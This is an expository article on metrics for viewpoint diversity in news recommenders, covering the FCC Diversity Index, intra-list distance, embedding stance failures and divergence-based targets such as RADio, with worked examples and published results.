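H(p̄) = Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ, p̄)

The first sum is diversity within outlets, and the second is diversity between them. If ten outlets all run the same single agency story, both sums are zero. If each runs a single story that no other outlet has, the total is 3.32 bits, all of it between outlets. Even between-outlet diversity measures differences in stories, not viewpoints, so a cooking site and a football site together score as very diverse.

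When overlap is used to measure independence, shared agency copy can make independent newsrooms look as if they control one another's coverage. Carragher and Carley studied 1,364 US news websites and compared a simple measure of independence from sister outlets with one that sets aside coverage common to the whole market. A larger share of AP articles lowered the simple measure about three times as much as the adjusted one. Common ownership also makes outlets' choices more alike.

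### The Diversity Index

In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, replaced its bans on owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station, or both television and radio stations, with limits based on a Diversity Index. The index was a kind of source count that measured how concentrated outlet ownership was in each local market. It deliberately ignored the views that outlets expressed, out of concern for the First Amendment's protection of speech (FCC, 2003).

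The FCC adapted its diversity index from antitrust practice, where regulators add up the squares of companies' market shares. A high score means concentration, so a lower score is better. The FCC weighted each medium using a survey of 3,136 people about where they got local news. Broadcast television got 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the Internet 12.5%. The FCC then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets.

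In the FCC's example city, "Anytown", one company owned two of eight television stations (8.5% of the media market) and three of 26 radio stations (2.9%). Squaring its total share of 11.4% added 130 points to the city's score. The city, with 39 outlets and 29 owners, scored 738, and any score below 1,000 counted as unconcentrated. N equal owners would score 10,000/N, so Anytown's 738 corresponds to between 13 and 14 equal owners, fewer than half of the 29 "voices" the FCC counted.

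In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted the antitrust formula as a starting point but sent the limits back to the FCC. It objected to the weight given to the Internet because the survey had not established which websites people used. Most local news online came from newspaper and television station sites, and the court reasoned that a site that only republishes its parent's reporting adds no independent viewpoint. The FCC had left out cable television because it doubted that cable supplied independent local news, and the court thought the same doubt applied to the Internet.

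The assumption of equal shares fared worse. In New York, a community college's television station counted for 1.5% of the media market, while the New York Times Company's daily newspaper and radio station together counted for 1.4%. In Anytown, giving one of the two daily newspapers 90% of the readers instead of half would raise the index from 738 to about 910.

The court also found that the limits didn't follow from the index. In markets with five television stations, the FCC allowed a company to combine a newspaper, a television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which raised the average score by 393 points, but prohibited combining a newspaper with two television stations, which raised it by 376.

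The index was a poor measure from the start, and nobody had the chance to make it worse by optimizing for it. Ambro (2011) recounts in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission*, a later opinion for the same court, that the court had suspended the 2003 rules and that the FCC abandoned the limits in its next review. Carragher and Carley report that the FCC still assesses viewpoint diversity using ownership counts and audience reach. They compared television captions from 2015 and 2016 and found that stations affiliated with the same network overlapped far more than random pairs, but stations that shared only an owner did not.

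## Distance between texts

Distance-based metrics measure how much the articles' texts differ, so they need no predefined topic labels. Developers still have to decide how to turn each text into numbers and how to combine the distances between pairs of articles into one score.

### Turning articles into vectors

The simplest method represents each article as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, that records how many times the article uses each word. Many systems then apply TF-IDF weighting, which multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore get high weights, and a word that occurs in every article gets a weight of zero. The cosine distance between two texts is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common.

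Three one-line articles could read "The rent cap will protect tenants" (A), "The rent cap will hurt tenants" (B), and "Controls on housing costs shield renters" (C). A and B share five of their six words, so their cosine similarity on plain word counts is 5/6 and their distance is 0.17. A and C share no words, so their distance is 1, although they make the same argument. ILD is therefore six times as high for a page with A and C as for a page with A and B, which gives both sides.

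Embeddings largely solve the problem with synonyms. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings, which would bring A and C much closer together. In theory, ILD could use a distance that accounts for viewpoints, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues note in their RADio article that in practice it usually doesn't.

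### Two far ends and an empty middle

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) report in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* that greedy selection always reaches at least half the highest possible ILD, and in practice nearly all of it. If the resulting page is bad, the cause is usually ILD, not the greedy method.

Suppose every article has a position on a left-right axis, and the distance between two articles is the gap between their positions. On the rent cap, −1 might be a call to freeze every rent, 0 a proposal to try a cap in one district, and 1 a call to abolish all controls. The pool has articles at −1, −0.9, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1, and the page has four slots. An even spread of −1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1 has an ILD of 1.1. The two most extreme articles from each side, −1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1, have an ILD of 1.3, so a reranker that maximizes ILD fills the page with near-duplicates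 from both ends.

The formula explains why. For four articles in order from left to right, the six distances add up to

3(x₄ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂)

Moving either of the inner articles outward always raises the total, even when it ends up beside an article already on the page. Greedy selection does only slightly better. If it starts with the article at −1, it adds the one at 1 next. The five remaining articles then tie, because each one's distances to the two ends add up to 2. Relevance breaks the tie, so a centrist article may fill the third slot. The fourth slot goes to the article at −0.9 or 0.9, regardless of which article fills the third.

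Ohsaka and Togashi prove that a list with the highest possible ILD can have a smallest distance of 0 between items, even when a list with no duplicates is available. Their construction puts many identical items at each end of a line and single items at the points between, and maximizing ILD selects only the identical items. Conversely, a list that maximizes the smallest distance is guaranteed to reach at least a fraction d/D of the best ILD, where d is that smallest distance and D is the largest distance between any two items in the pool.

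Cosine distance has a related weakness. For vectors of length 1, ILD simplifies to

ILD = k/(k − 1) × (1 − |m|²)

where k is the number of articles and |m| is the length of their average vector. Two copies of one vector and two copies of its opposite average to zero, and so do four vectors pointing north, south, east and west. Both lists score 4/3, the maximum for four articles. Cosine ILD doesn't favour the duplicates, but it doesn't penalize them either, provided that the page as a whole is balanced.

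Ohsaka and Togashi tested how often this matters outside constructed cases, using 3,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and 720 magazine subscriptions from Amazon's reviews. They based the distance between two items either on which users had rated them or on how much their genres overlapped. For list lengths from 2 to 128, they compared the smallest distance between any two items in a list built for ILD with the smallest distance in a list built to maximize it. On average, the ILD list's smallest distance was 42% of the other list's for films by ratings, 15% for films by genre, 21% for magazines by ratings and 38% for magazines by genre. Lists built to maximize the smallest distance reached 94% to 98% of the best ILD.

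ILD still did better on these data than random selection, which reached at most 14% of the benchmark. On 1,000 artificial points in a flattened ellipse, which resembles the left-right axis, random selection reached 19% and ILD only 4%.

Neither dataset contains news or compares texts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a news page would be affected. The averages also mostly reflect long lists. In the film data, the examples of duplicates come from lists of 23 and 34 items, far longer than a five-slot page. Films can differ in many ways at once, so maximizing ILD can select many widely different films before it selects duplicates. A left-right axis has only two extremes, so repetition starts by the fourth article. The risk to a short news page is therefore greatest when its distance measure covers only one political dimension.

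### Minimum distance and Gaussian ILD

One repair is to maximize the smallest distance on the page, which Ohsaka and Togashi call dispersion. They also propose Gaussian ILD, which replaces each distance d with

√(2 − 2 exp(−d²/2σ²))

and then averages as before. This curve flattens out, so once two articles are a few multiples of σ apart, moving them further apart adds almost nothing. Near-duplicates then cost more than extreme articles can make up for. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that the measure approaches ordinary ILD as σ grows and minimum distance as σ shrinks. On the left-right axis:

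| Page | ILD | Minimum distance | Gaussian ILD, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian ILD, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.9, 0.9, 1 | **1.30** | 0.1 | 1.01 | **0.58** |
| −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1 | 1.10 | **0.6** | **1.24** | 0.52 |
| −1, 0, 0.3, 1 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.49 |

The even spread has the largest minimum distance, but greedy selection doesn't find it. Starting from −1, it adds 1, then 0, and then either −0.3 or 0.3, which gives a minimum of 0.3, half the best possible. The page still includes the centre, which matters more to readers than the lost points. Gaussian ILD is highest for the even spread when σ is 0.5 and for the two extremes when σ is 2, so setting σ too high brings back the original problem.

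The better metric depends on the structure of the debate. Minimum distance fails when all the articles fall into two camps, with tiny differences inside each camp and a distance of 1 between them. Any page with three or more articles then has a minimum distance near 0, so the metric can't distinguish a page split two and two from one split three and one. Ordinary ILD can, because it is about 0.67 for the first page and 0.5 for the second.

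The metrics can also let near-duplicates through when they are combined with relevance. Ohsaka and Togashi built lists of 50 films for 2,800 users, and ILD left near-identical films in most users' lists. Minimum distance and Gaussian ILD did better at a moderate λ, with little loss of accuracy. But when relevance had a high weight, most lists soon contained two very similar films. The minimum distance was then close to 0 and no later choice could raise it, so the reranker chose the remaining films by relevance alone. Two copies of the same agency story would have the same effect on a news page.

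Gaussian ILD avoids this collapse, but the researchers adapted σ to each list as they built it, so scores for different lists are not comparable, and on one artificial dataset random lists could score highest. An editor could use this version to build pages but not to check whether this month's pages are more diverse than last month's.

### Why word-count distances are nearly all high

Choosing articles that are far apart only helps if the distances between articles differ meaningfully. In the RADio experiments on MIND, Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculated ILD from TF-IDF vectors of the full texts. Four neural recommenders scored between 0.984 and 0.990, and a list of the most popular articles scored 0.918. The researchers attribute the high scores to the nature of language, since any two texts have little in common unless the measure accounts for synonyms.

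A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Two unrelated articles might share 100 common words, each with a weight of 0.5, while each article has 200 rarer words, each with a weight of 4, that the other lacks. Their cosine is 25/3,225, so the distance is 0.99. If the articles are about the same subject and share 20 of the rarer words, the distance falls only to 0.89. Five articles on the rent cap would then have an ILD of about 0.89 whether they all agreed or all disagreed.

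The neural recommenders were at most 0.016 below the maximum, so a reranker could barely improve on them. In the usual objective, differences that small hardly affect the choice of articles unless λ is close to 1. Developers can restore the diversity term's influence by rescaling the distances so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The reranker's choices may then depend on incidental vocabulary, such as the ingredients in a recipe or the surnames in a match report.

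The most-popular list's lower ILD score is also hard to interpret. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suspect that popular articles on MSN were often about sport or lifestyle and therefore shared a vocabulary. On RADio's representation measure, which compares mentions of politicians and parties with those in the candidate pool, the most-popular list scored 0.127, inside the neural recommenders' range of 0.123 to 0.136. So the list that differed most clearly in ILD did not stand out on the measure closest to viewpoint. Vrijenhoek and colleagues couldn't calculate ILD for random lists, which would have shown how much of a score near 0.99 comes from language alone.

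### Same subject, opposite stance

Embeddings produce a more useful spread of distances, but the distances mostly reflect subject. The clearest test is in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), which aims to group people on online deliberation platforms by what they believe. The test uses statements by real participants, each rewritten twice by a language model. One version keeps the opinion and changes the wording, and the other keeps most of the wording and reverses the opinion. An embedding passes if it places the original closer to the version with the same opinion, which would happen half the time by chance.

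In one example, the original text says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A reversed version, with "illegal" and "a place", has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.82. The corresponding distances are 0.13 and 0.18, so a reranker that maximizes ILD would add the paraphrase and leave out the opposing statement.

The table gives the share of comparisons that four widely used models got right, on participants' real votes and on the 875 rewritten cases. The last column gives the results on the rewritten cases after the researchers trained each model further on synthetic examples of the same kind.

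| Model | Real votes | Rewritten cases | Rewritten cases after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Embedding similarity does help predict real votes. People approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. Blair and colleagues explain the contrast with the rewritten cases by splitting similarity into two parts, one reflecting stance and the other reflecting topic, wording and style. Cosine similarity adds the two with equal weight. In ordinary text the two parts tend to agree, because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary. In the rewritten cases they conflict, and wording usually affects the score more than stance does.

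Embedding distance is thus a weak measure of viewpoint in ordinary lists and a misleading one where wording and stance conflict. Optimization may well push a news page towards such conflicts. A rebuttal usually repeats the terms of the article it answers, so the two are close in embedding distance, and a reranker that maximizes ILD avoids articles close to those already chosen. The evidence is indirect, since Blair and colleagues tested opinion statements and artificially rewrote the hard cases. News articles contain much more factual detail, which could make embedding distance depend even more on subject matter.

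Asking a model for arguments with a particular stance doesn't reliably return them. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three they tried, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting the stance word from the instruction barely changed the similarity scores. A slower model that processes the instruction and the argument together lowered the error rate only to 38.5%.

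Further training cut the errors to 2% but caused a new problem, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. The models learned to rely on words such as "supports" and "refutes" and became less sensitive to the subject. In one set of test arguments, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In a news reranker, the same fault could place an article for the rent cap beside one against a new stadium. The measured distance between them would be large, but the page would have no second view on rents.

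Blair and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overcorrecting. Their gains on real votes were small, with the best model rising from 65.2% to 68.6%. An earlier stance-aware model, from *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024), scored 58.5% on the same votes, below the untrained sentence-T5-XL. Fitting a separate correction for each topic to participants' votes did much better, reaching 77.6%. Around 50 labeled comparisons per topic were enough to beat the general model. A news site would need its readers to say which articles they agree with on every new issue, because clicks don't show agreement.

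### Distance between frames

Another approach replaces general similarity with distance on chosen features, most often frames. Frames can be used to distinguish articles with the same topic label, but an article's frame doesn't determine its position. Suppose the distance between two articles is 0 if they have the same frame and 1 otherwise. Three articles in favour of the rent cap could argue from economics, fairness and law respectively, which would give them the maximum ILD of 1. Two articles that argue for and against the cap on economic grounds would have a distance of 0.

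*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* uses a finer definition, in which a frame defines a problem, attributes causes, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. The software looks for each element in a different part of the article, then compares articles on all four. For problems, it compares topics in the opening paragraphs. For causes and remedies, it compares subject categories, so an article that recommends introducing the cap and one that recommends rejecting it could be rated identical on remedies. The moral comparison is the most sensitive to stance because it uses the tone of paragraphs about the same subject.

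The researchers tested the method on 214 Dutch opinion pieces about four issues. As they raised the weight on diversity from zero to the maximum, the average "viewpoint diversity" of three-article lists rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. The diversity score was the average of two distances, one between broad subject channels and one between topics. The reranker used the same kind of topic model as the score did, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the result. An earlier method that kept topics out of the reranker had reached only 0.41. When the researchers searched for the best weights, the moral element got 0.1, the lowest value allowed, on all four issues.

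Other measures got worse. At full diversity, the most frequently chosen article appeared two to four times as often as before, and some publishers disappeared from the lists. The researchers suggest that the method amplified a few outliers, much as ILD favours the ends of an axis. They then ran a two-week trial with 2,076 users of Blendle, a Dutch news platform. Readers clicked on an article in 25% of the diversified sets and 31% of the ordinary ones, and finished the articles they opened about equally often. The researchers did not ask readers whether they had encountered different viewpoints, so the trial shows that people will tolerate such lists but not that the lists achieve their purpose.

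Using the fifteen general frames described earlier, Dattawad and colleagues measured how closely frames follow news categories. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other), the association was 0.25 in the Portuguese data and 0.33 in the Danish, so frames add information beyond the category. At the strongest setting, Portuguese readers got an average of 1.8 frames that were new to them, while Danish readers got 0.2 because they had already seen nearly twelve of the fifteen. The model's ability to rank clicked articles above unclicked ones (its AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by 11 points in the Portuguese data and by 5 in the Danish. The frame classifier's mistakes also affect these figures.

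Adding more features doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a four-article list that varies in topic but not in framing, which scores 0.33. That is the result if the list has two articles on each of two topics and the distance averages topic and framing, since four of the six pairs then differ on one of the two features. A list with one topic and two evenly split framings would also score 0.33, although it would be better for showing readers different views of an issue.

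*Democratizing News Recommenders* describes a system that searches for articles after reversing some of five features, including sentiment, political leaning and frame. Reversing three gave an embedding ILD of 0.696, the highest in the experiment. Reversing all five lowered it to 0.590, below the 0.620 of random lists, even though these articles differed most from what readers had read before. The search probably gathered articles from a single region opposite the reader's history. High ILD also did not reliably indicate democratic value. The paper scores lists on how well they fit the deliberative model, using measures of fragmentation, tone and representation. No setting of the system scored above 0.561, while a baseline that picked articles at random from 50 clusters scored 0.869 with an ILD of 0.601.

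Holding the topic fixed before measuring distance keeps a recommender from substituting differences in topic for differences in stance. *Constructing Political Coordinates* aims for what it calls pointed diversity, recommending articles on topics from the reader's recent history but with a different political bias. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) reports a small simulation of ten readers, who each got recommendations after reading one article. The researchers compared MMR based on embedding similarity with a method that used predicted stances, and present the results as a sign that stance predictions can promote political diversity. They measured diversity as the entropy of the articles' political preferences, so the simulation supports the method only to the extent that those preferences match positions on the issue.

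## Divergence from a target distribution

Unlike entropy and ILD, a divergence metric needs a target distribution, so someone has to decide in advance what the page should contain. A reranker can match the target exactly and still fail readers, because the target is bad or the labels it counts don't capture viewpoints.

### Why a high score can be good or bad

Vrijenhoek and colleagues report RADio scores as the square root of the JS divergence between the recommended list and either the candidate pool, the reader's history or another reader's list. Scores range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

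The score gives the size of the difference but not its direction, and the models of democracy call for different scores. For representation, the participatory model calls for low divergence from the pool and the critical model for high divergence, while the deliberative model's equal space usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose 70% of the political articles in a pool mention the government and 30% mention the opposition:

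| Government / opposition articles in a list of ten | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.41 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 / 3 | 0 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.17 |
| 3 / 7 | 0.34 |
| 0 / 10 | 0.70 |

The balanced list scores lower than the list with nine government articles, so a higher score doesn't mean a more balanced list. A reranker that maximizes divergence from this pool picks ten opposition articles, and one that minimizes it picks seven government articles and three opposition articles. To get a balanced list, a developer has to set a 50/50 target and minimize divergence from it.

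### Random lists on MIND

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommenders on MIND: four neural models trained on clicks, a ranking by popularity, and a random order. They scored the top ten articles in each list, giving more weight to higher-ranked articles. They also reported NDCG, which measures from 0 to 1 how close to the top a ranking puts the articles that readers clicked.

| Measure | Neural models | Most popular | Random |
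|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | 0.566–0.585 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| Calibration, complexity | 0.355–0.363 | 0.348 | 0.398 |
| Fragmentation | 0.884–0.905 | 0.892 | 0.944 |
| Activation | 0.179–0.184 | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| Representation | 0.123–0.136 | 0.127 | 0.258 |
| Alternative voices | 0.036–0.041 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| NDCG | 0.407–0.416 | 0.275 | 0.295 |

The random lists diverged most on every measure, and their relevance was poor. Vrijenhoek and colleagues did not accept that the random recommender best suits the critical model, even though high scores on activation, representation and alternative voices are desirable under that model. A random draw favours no party or kind of speaker, so over many readers it reproduces the distribution in the pool, whereas a recommender following the critical model should invert it.

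The size of the gap also depends on the divergence formula. With KL divergence instead, the random lists scored 1.125 on representation and the neural models scored 0.105 to 0.124, so a twofold gap became at least ninefold. KL divergence rises sharply when a list lacks a group present in the pool, and short random lists often lack one.

### How much of a score is sampling noise

A short list rarely has the same mix as the pool, even when nothing biases the selection. Take a large pool split evenly between two groups and a list of five articles, with no rank discount. Five articles can't split evenly, so the best possible list is three to two, which scores 0.085. A list of four to one scores 0.27, and a list from one group scores 0.56. A random draw produces these splits with probabilities of 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, so its average score is

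0.625 × 0.085 + 0.3125 × 0.270 + 0.0625 × 0.558 ≈ 0.17

This is all noise, since the procedure treats both groups alike. The noise shrinks as lists get longer and grows with the number of groups:

| Pool | Articles in the list | Best possible score | Average score of a random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 5 | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Two equal groups | 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Two equal groups | 20 | 0 | 0.08 |
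| Two equal groups | 100 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Five equal groups | 5 | 0 | 0.44 |

The score also depends on the size of the pool. If the pool has only ten articles, five from each group, the average score for a random list of five falls from 0.17 to 0.13. If the list includes the whole pool, the score is 0 for every recommender. MIND seldom offers more than 20 candidates, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues point out that without a cutoff or a rank discount, three of their measures would show no divergence.

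Noise explains why random lists don't score 0, but not why they scored twice as high as the neural models on representation, because the neural lists had the same cutoff and should contain similar noise. The most-popular recommender is a useful check because it broke ties at random, and many articles in MIND had one click or none. Its relevance was as poor as the random recommender's, yet its representation score was in line with those of the neural models. The researchers mention that they made the random selection later in the pipeline than the other recommendations. If that step produced shorter lists or used different candidates, it would widen the gap, though this is only a guess.

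Heitz and colleagues later found no such gap. They scored lists of 20 articles without a rank discount:

| Dataset | Representation, neural models | Representation, random lists |
|---|---|---|
| EB-NeRD (Danish) | 0.362–0.372 | 0.366 |
| MIND (English) | 0.280–0.305 | 0.301 |
| NeMig (German, on migration) | 0.545–0.568 | 0.541 |

This is the pattern to expect if the click models make little use of party mentions. The score then depends mostly on the length of the list and the number of groups, so a figure such as 0.37 can't be interpreted without knowing what random lists of the same length score. In *RADio-* (2024), which introduces a simplified version of the code, Vrijenhoek similarly writes that it is hard to say what a good divergence would be, and compares each algorithm with a baseline.

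Averaging scores over readers can also hide a bias. Suppose a reranker gives every reader three government articles and two opposition articles from an evenly split pool. Each list scores 0.085, half the average score of random lists, but readers as a group see the government 60% of the time. Random lists score worse individually but show the two sides equally overall. A site that tracks only the average score would prefer the biased reranker. The bias would show up in the divergence of all the lists combined, which stays at 0.085 for the reranker and falls towards 0 for random lists.

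### Hitting the target exactly

Most of the evidence on optimizing for a target comes from experiments with one mix of party mentions. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, present a recommender that selects articles to fit that mix directly, and Heitz and colleagues apply the same mix in their rerankers. Both also set a target for tone. As described earlier, greedy reranking brought party Gini on the Danish data down to 0.250 and barely moved topic Gini. The figure of 0.250 is exactly what the target mix scores. (The Gini formula given earlier yields 0.20 for this mix. The published values match a version that multiplies it by 5/4, so that a list with only one of the five groups scores 1.)

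Heitz and colleagues also tried a click-driven reranker, which simulates readers who mostly click on the top items and then penalizes articles that share attributes with the clicked ones. The table compares lists of 20 Danish articles built from the recommendations of LSTUR, one of the neural models.

| List | Representation | Party Gini | Party ILD | Tone Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.372 | 0.874 | 0.343 | 0.645 |
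| LSTUR, reranked toward the target | 0.546 | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.133 |
| LSTUR, click-driven reranker | 0.731 | 0.853 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Random | 0.366 | 0.873 | 0.346 | 0.634 |
| Stated ideal | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.133 |

The click-driven reranker has by far the best representation score, although its party mentions are about as unequal as those in random lists and its mix of tones is more unequal. A party Gini of 0.853 corresponds to a list with 88% of its articles in one group and 3% in each of the other four.

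The problem comes from the stated ideal for representation, a divergence of 1.000. A list could reach it only by having nothing in common with the pool, which is impossible because every article on the list comes from the pool. Li and colleagues, who use the same ideal, say they aim for large divergence because the Danish pool doesn't mention parties equally. A list that mentions parties equally does diverge from such a pool, but so does a list that is unequal in some other way.

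Their figures for the pool show how far apart the two goals are:

| Party mentions | Danish pool | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Governing parties | 2.66% | 15% |
| Opposition parties | 0.88% | 15% |
| Both | 0.41% | 15% |
| Independent or foreign parties | 16.96% | 15% |
| None | 79.09% | 40% |

With these five groups, a list that matches the target exactly has a divergence of 0.45 from the pool. The reranked lists scored 0.546, so the published metric presumably groups parties differently. A list of 20 articles that all mention only the opposition scores 0.98, and the pool of more than 4,400 articles had enough of them to fill such a list. A reranker that optimized for the stated ideal would therefore select 20 opposition articles over the mix its developers chose.

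Reranking toward the explicit target avoids that failure but allows others. The target covers party and tone separately. In a list of 20, it requires three articles on governing parties and three on the opposition, and four clearly positive and four clearly negative articles. All three government articles could be positive and all three opposition articles negative, and the list would still match both targets. By default, the recommender by Li and colleagues picks the matching list that best fits the click patterns of similar readers. If supporters of the government like to read flattering stories about it, the default favours the slanted list.

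A developer could close this gap by setting a target for each combination of party and tone, but some combinations would have very few articles. Only 2.48% of the Danish articles are clearly positive. If tone were unrelated to party, a pool of 4,400 articles would contain about one clearly positive article that mentions only the opposition.

Even the simple target is hard to meet from a small pool of articles. The median reader session in the Danish test data showed only 11 articles, so Li and colleagues let their recommender choose from the whole test pool. If an 11-article candidate list has the same mix as the dataset, the chance that it contains even one article mentioning only the opposition is about 9%. When the recommender can't find a full list that meets the target, it fills the remaining slots with random articles. A live site with a small candidate list would therefore match the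 target much less closely than the experiments, which matched it exactly.

Attributes outside the target can move either way. Li and colleagues deliberately left topic out of the target to see how it would change. With LSTUR and the same greedy reranker, topic Gini improved from 0.855 to 0.786 on MIND but worsened from 0.850 to 0.904 on the German data. An editor who wants both party balance and a spread of topics has to include both in the target, and each added attribute leaves fewer lists to choose from.

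### Skewed targets

A divergence metric can't detect bias in a publisher's article pool when that pool is the target distribution. Suppose 95% of a newsroom's articles on a rent cap support it and 5% oppose it. A page of five supporting articles has a divergence of 0.16. Replacing one of them with an opposing article raises the divergence to 0.20, so a reranker that minimizes divergence picks the page with no opposing articles.

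In the Danish pool, articles that mention only governing parties outnumber those that mention only the opposition by three to one. A reflective list would have the same ratio. The dataset doesn't contain the facts needed to determine whether this ratio represents Danish politics fairly or results from slanted coverage.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest external targets, such as the output of competitors or state-funded media, or the official distribution of parties in government. These would show when a newsroom differs from the others, but not when all newsrooms share the same gap. A target based on party strength also leaves out positions that no party holds. If no party in the rent-cap debate backed public housing, for example, the target would omit that position.

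A uniform target, which gives every news category the same share, has its own distortions. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared it on the Danish data with an "editorial" target, which copies the category mix in the candidate lists on the reasoning that editors curate those lists. Greedy reranking toward the editorial target improved the model's ability to rank clicked articles above unclicked ones, while the uniform target generally reduced it. Several of the researchers work for the publisher of *Ekstra Bladet*, the tabloid that the data come from.

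The greedy reranker came very close to the uniform target, reducing KL divergence over each reader's top ten articles from 4.872 to 0.028. With nine categories, a list that has two articles in one category and one in each of the others has a KL divergence of 0.028 from a uniform target, using natural logarithms. So at full strength practically every reader got all nine categories in nearly equal amounts. Consumer affairs, music and private finance each got one or two of the ten places, as did news.

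Meanwhile the number of candidate articles that reached at least one reader fell from 137 of 155 (88.4%) to 120 (77.4%). Each reader's list became more varied by category, but readers as a group saw fewer different articles. When every page must include a category with few articles, the same articles keep appearing.

Kruse and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It multiplies each article's click probability by the category's target share divided by the share the model gives it. If opinion pieces get 2% of the model's probability and the target is 10%, each opinion piece's probability is multiplied by five, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. This corrects the category totals over the whole candidate list, but a page shows only the ten articles with the highest probabilities. With the uniform target, the divergence of the top ten fell from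 4.87 to 3.16 at a steering weight of 0.3. Stronger steering then increased the divergence it was meant to reduce, to 4.03 near full weight. The researchers say that no method is best in general and that the choice depends on whether a publisher cares most about clicks, divergence or coverage.

### Which categories are close to each other

Divergence treats every category as equally different from every other. If a pool is divided equally among far-left, left, right and far-right parties, a list that doubles the far left's share by dropping the left has the same divergence from the pool (0.39) as one that doubles it by dropping the far right. The first list still gives half of its articles to each side of the centre, but the second gives three quarters to the left-wing parties. Vrijenhoek and colleagues list this among the limitations of their metrics.

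Numerical attributes have a related problem, because the software must sort their values into bins before comparing distributions. The simplified RADio code uses ten bins by default. Suppose sentiment strength runs from 0 to 1 and every article in the pool scores 0.21. A list of articles that all score 0.19 falls into a different bin and gets the maximum divergence of 1, while a list of articles that all score 0.29 gets 0. Real distributions are wider, which reduces the effect, but a developer can still change the score by moving a bin's edge, without changing any recommendations.

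*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) shows the same flaws in a measure of whether recommended items are as popular as those a user usually chooses. The measure sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and takes the JS divergence. It can give the same score to a user who gets overly popular items and one who gets overly obscure items, and it misses any change within a category. The paper's replacement compares cumulative distributions, meaning the share of items below each level of popularity. Cumulative shares also distinguish the two lists in the four-party example. The first differs from the pool by 25 points only at the boundary between far left and left, and the second differs by 25 points at all three boundaries. This works for news only if parties fit on one left-right line, and the positions in many debates, including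 the one over the rent cap, don't.

Finer categories also raise the score even if the articles stay the same. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured topic calibration on MIND, the average divergence was around 0.6 with the main categories and around 0.8 with subcategories such as American football and baseball. Part of that rise probably comes from the noise that more groups add, and part may come from a real mismatch with readers' narrower interests.

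Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. In *RADio*, representation covers mentions of politicians and parties. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, it covers frames, and "alternative voices" compares a list's frames with those in the reader's history, regardless of who is speaking. Under that definition, a publisher could score high on alternative voices without quoting anyone from a minority group.

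### The case for explicit targets

Supporters of target distributions can accept these faults and still argue that an explicit target is better than an implicit one. Maximizing entropy, for example, implicitly targets a uniform distribution that nobody chose. Vrijenhoek and colleagues design a divergence metric by asking three questions: which attribute to measure, what to compare it with, and whether the divergence should be low or high. Editors can answer these without knowing how the reranker works. Li and colleagues make the same argument for their target, since party mentions, topics and tone are terms that newsrooms already use.

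When presenting the simplified RADio code, Vrijenhoek recommends imperfect metrics that an organization fully understands over opaque ones, such as the judgements of an off-the-shelf language model. Vrijenhoek argues that people can criticize a crude metric and improve it.

The experiments above partly support the argument. Because Heitz and colleagues published their ideal value for representation and Li and colleagues published the mix of the pool, anyone can calculate that the ideal cannot be reached and rewards one-sided lists. Kruse and colleagues could show how much each of two targets reduced clicks and coverage because both targets were written down as numbers. The same kind of mistake would be much harder to find in a relevance model trained on clicks.

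An explicit target helps only if someone examines it, however. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of "ethics-washing", in which an organization adopts a metric as a formality, and they want editors, managers and engineers to choose the target together and document their reasons. The target also exposes only some of the choices behind the score. An editor can object to giving the opposition 15% of the list, but can't tell from that figure whether the software correctly identified which articles mention the opposition.

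## Articles chosen because a classifier mislabeled them

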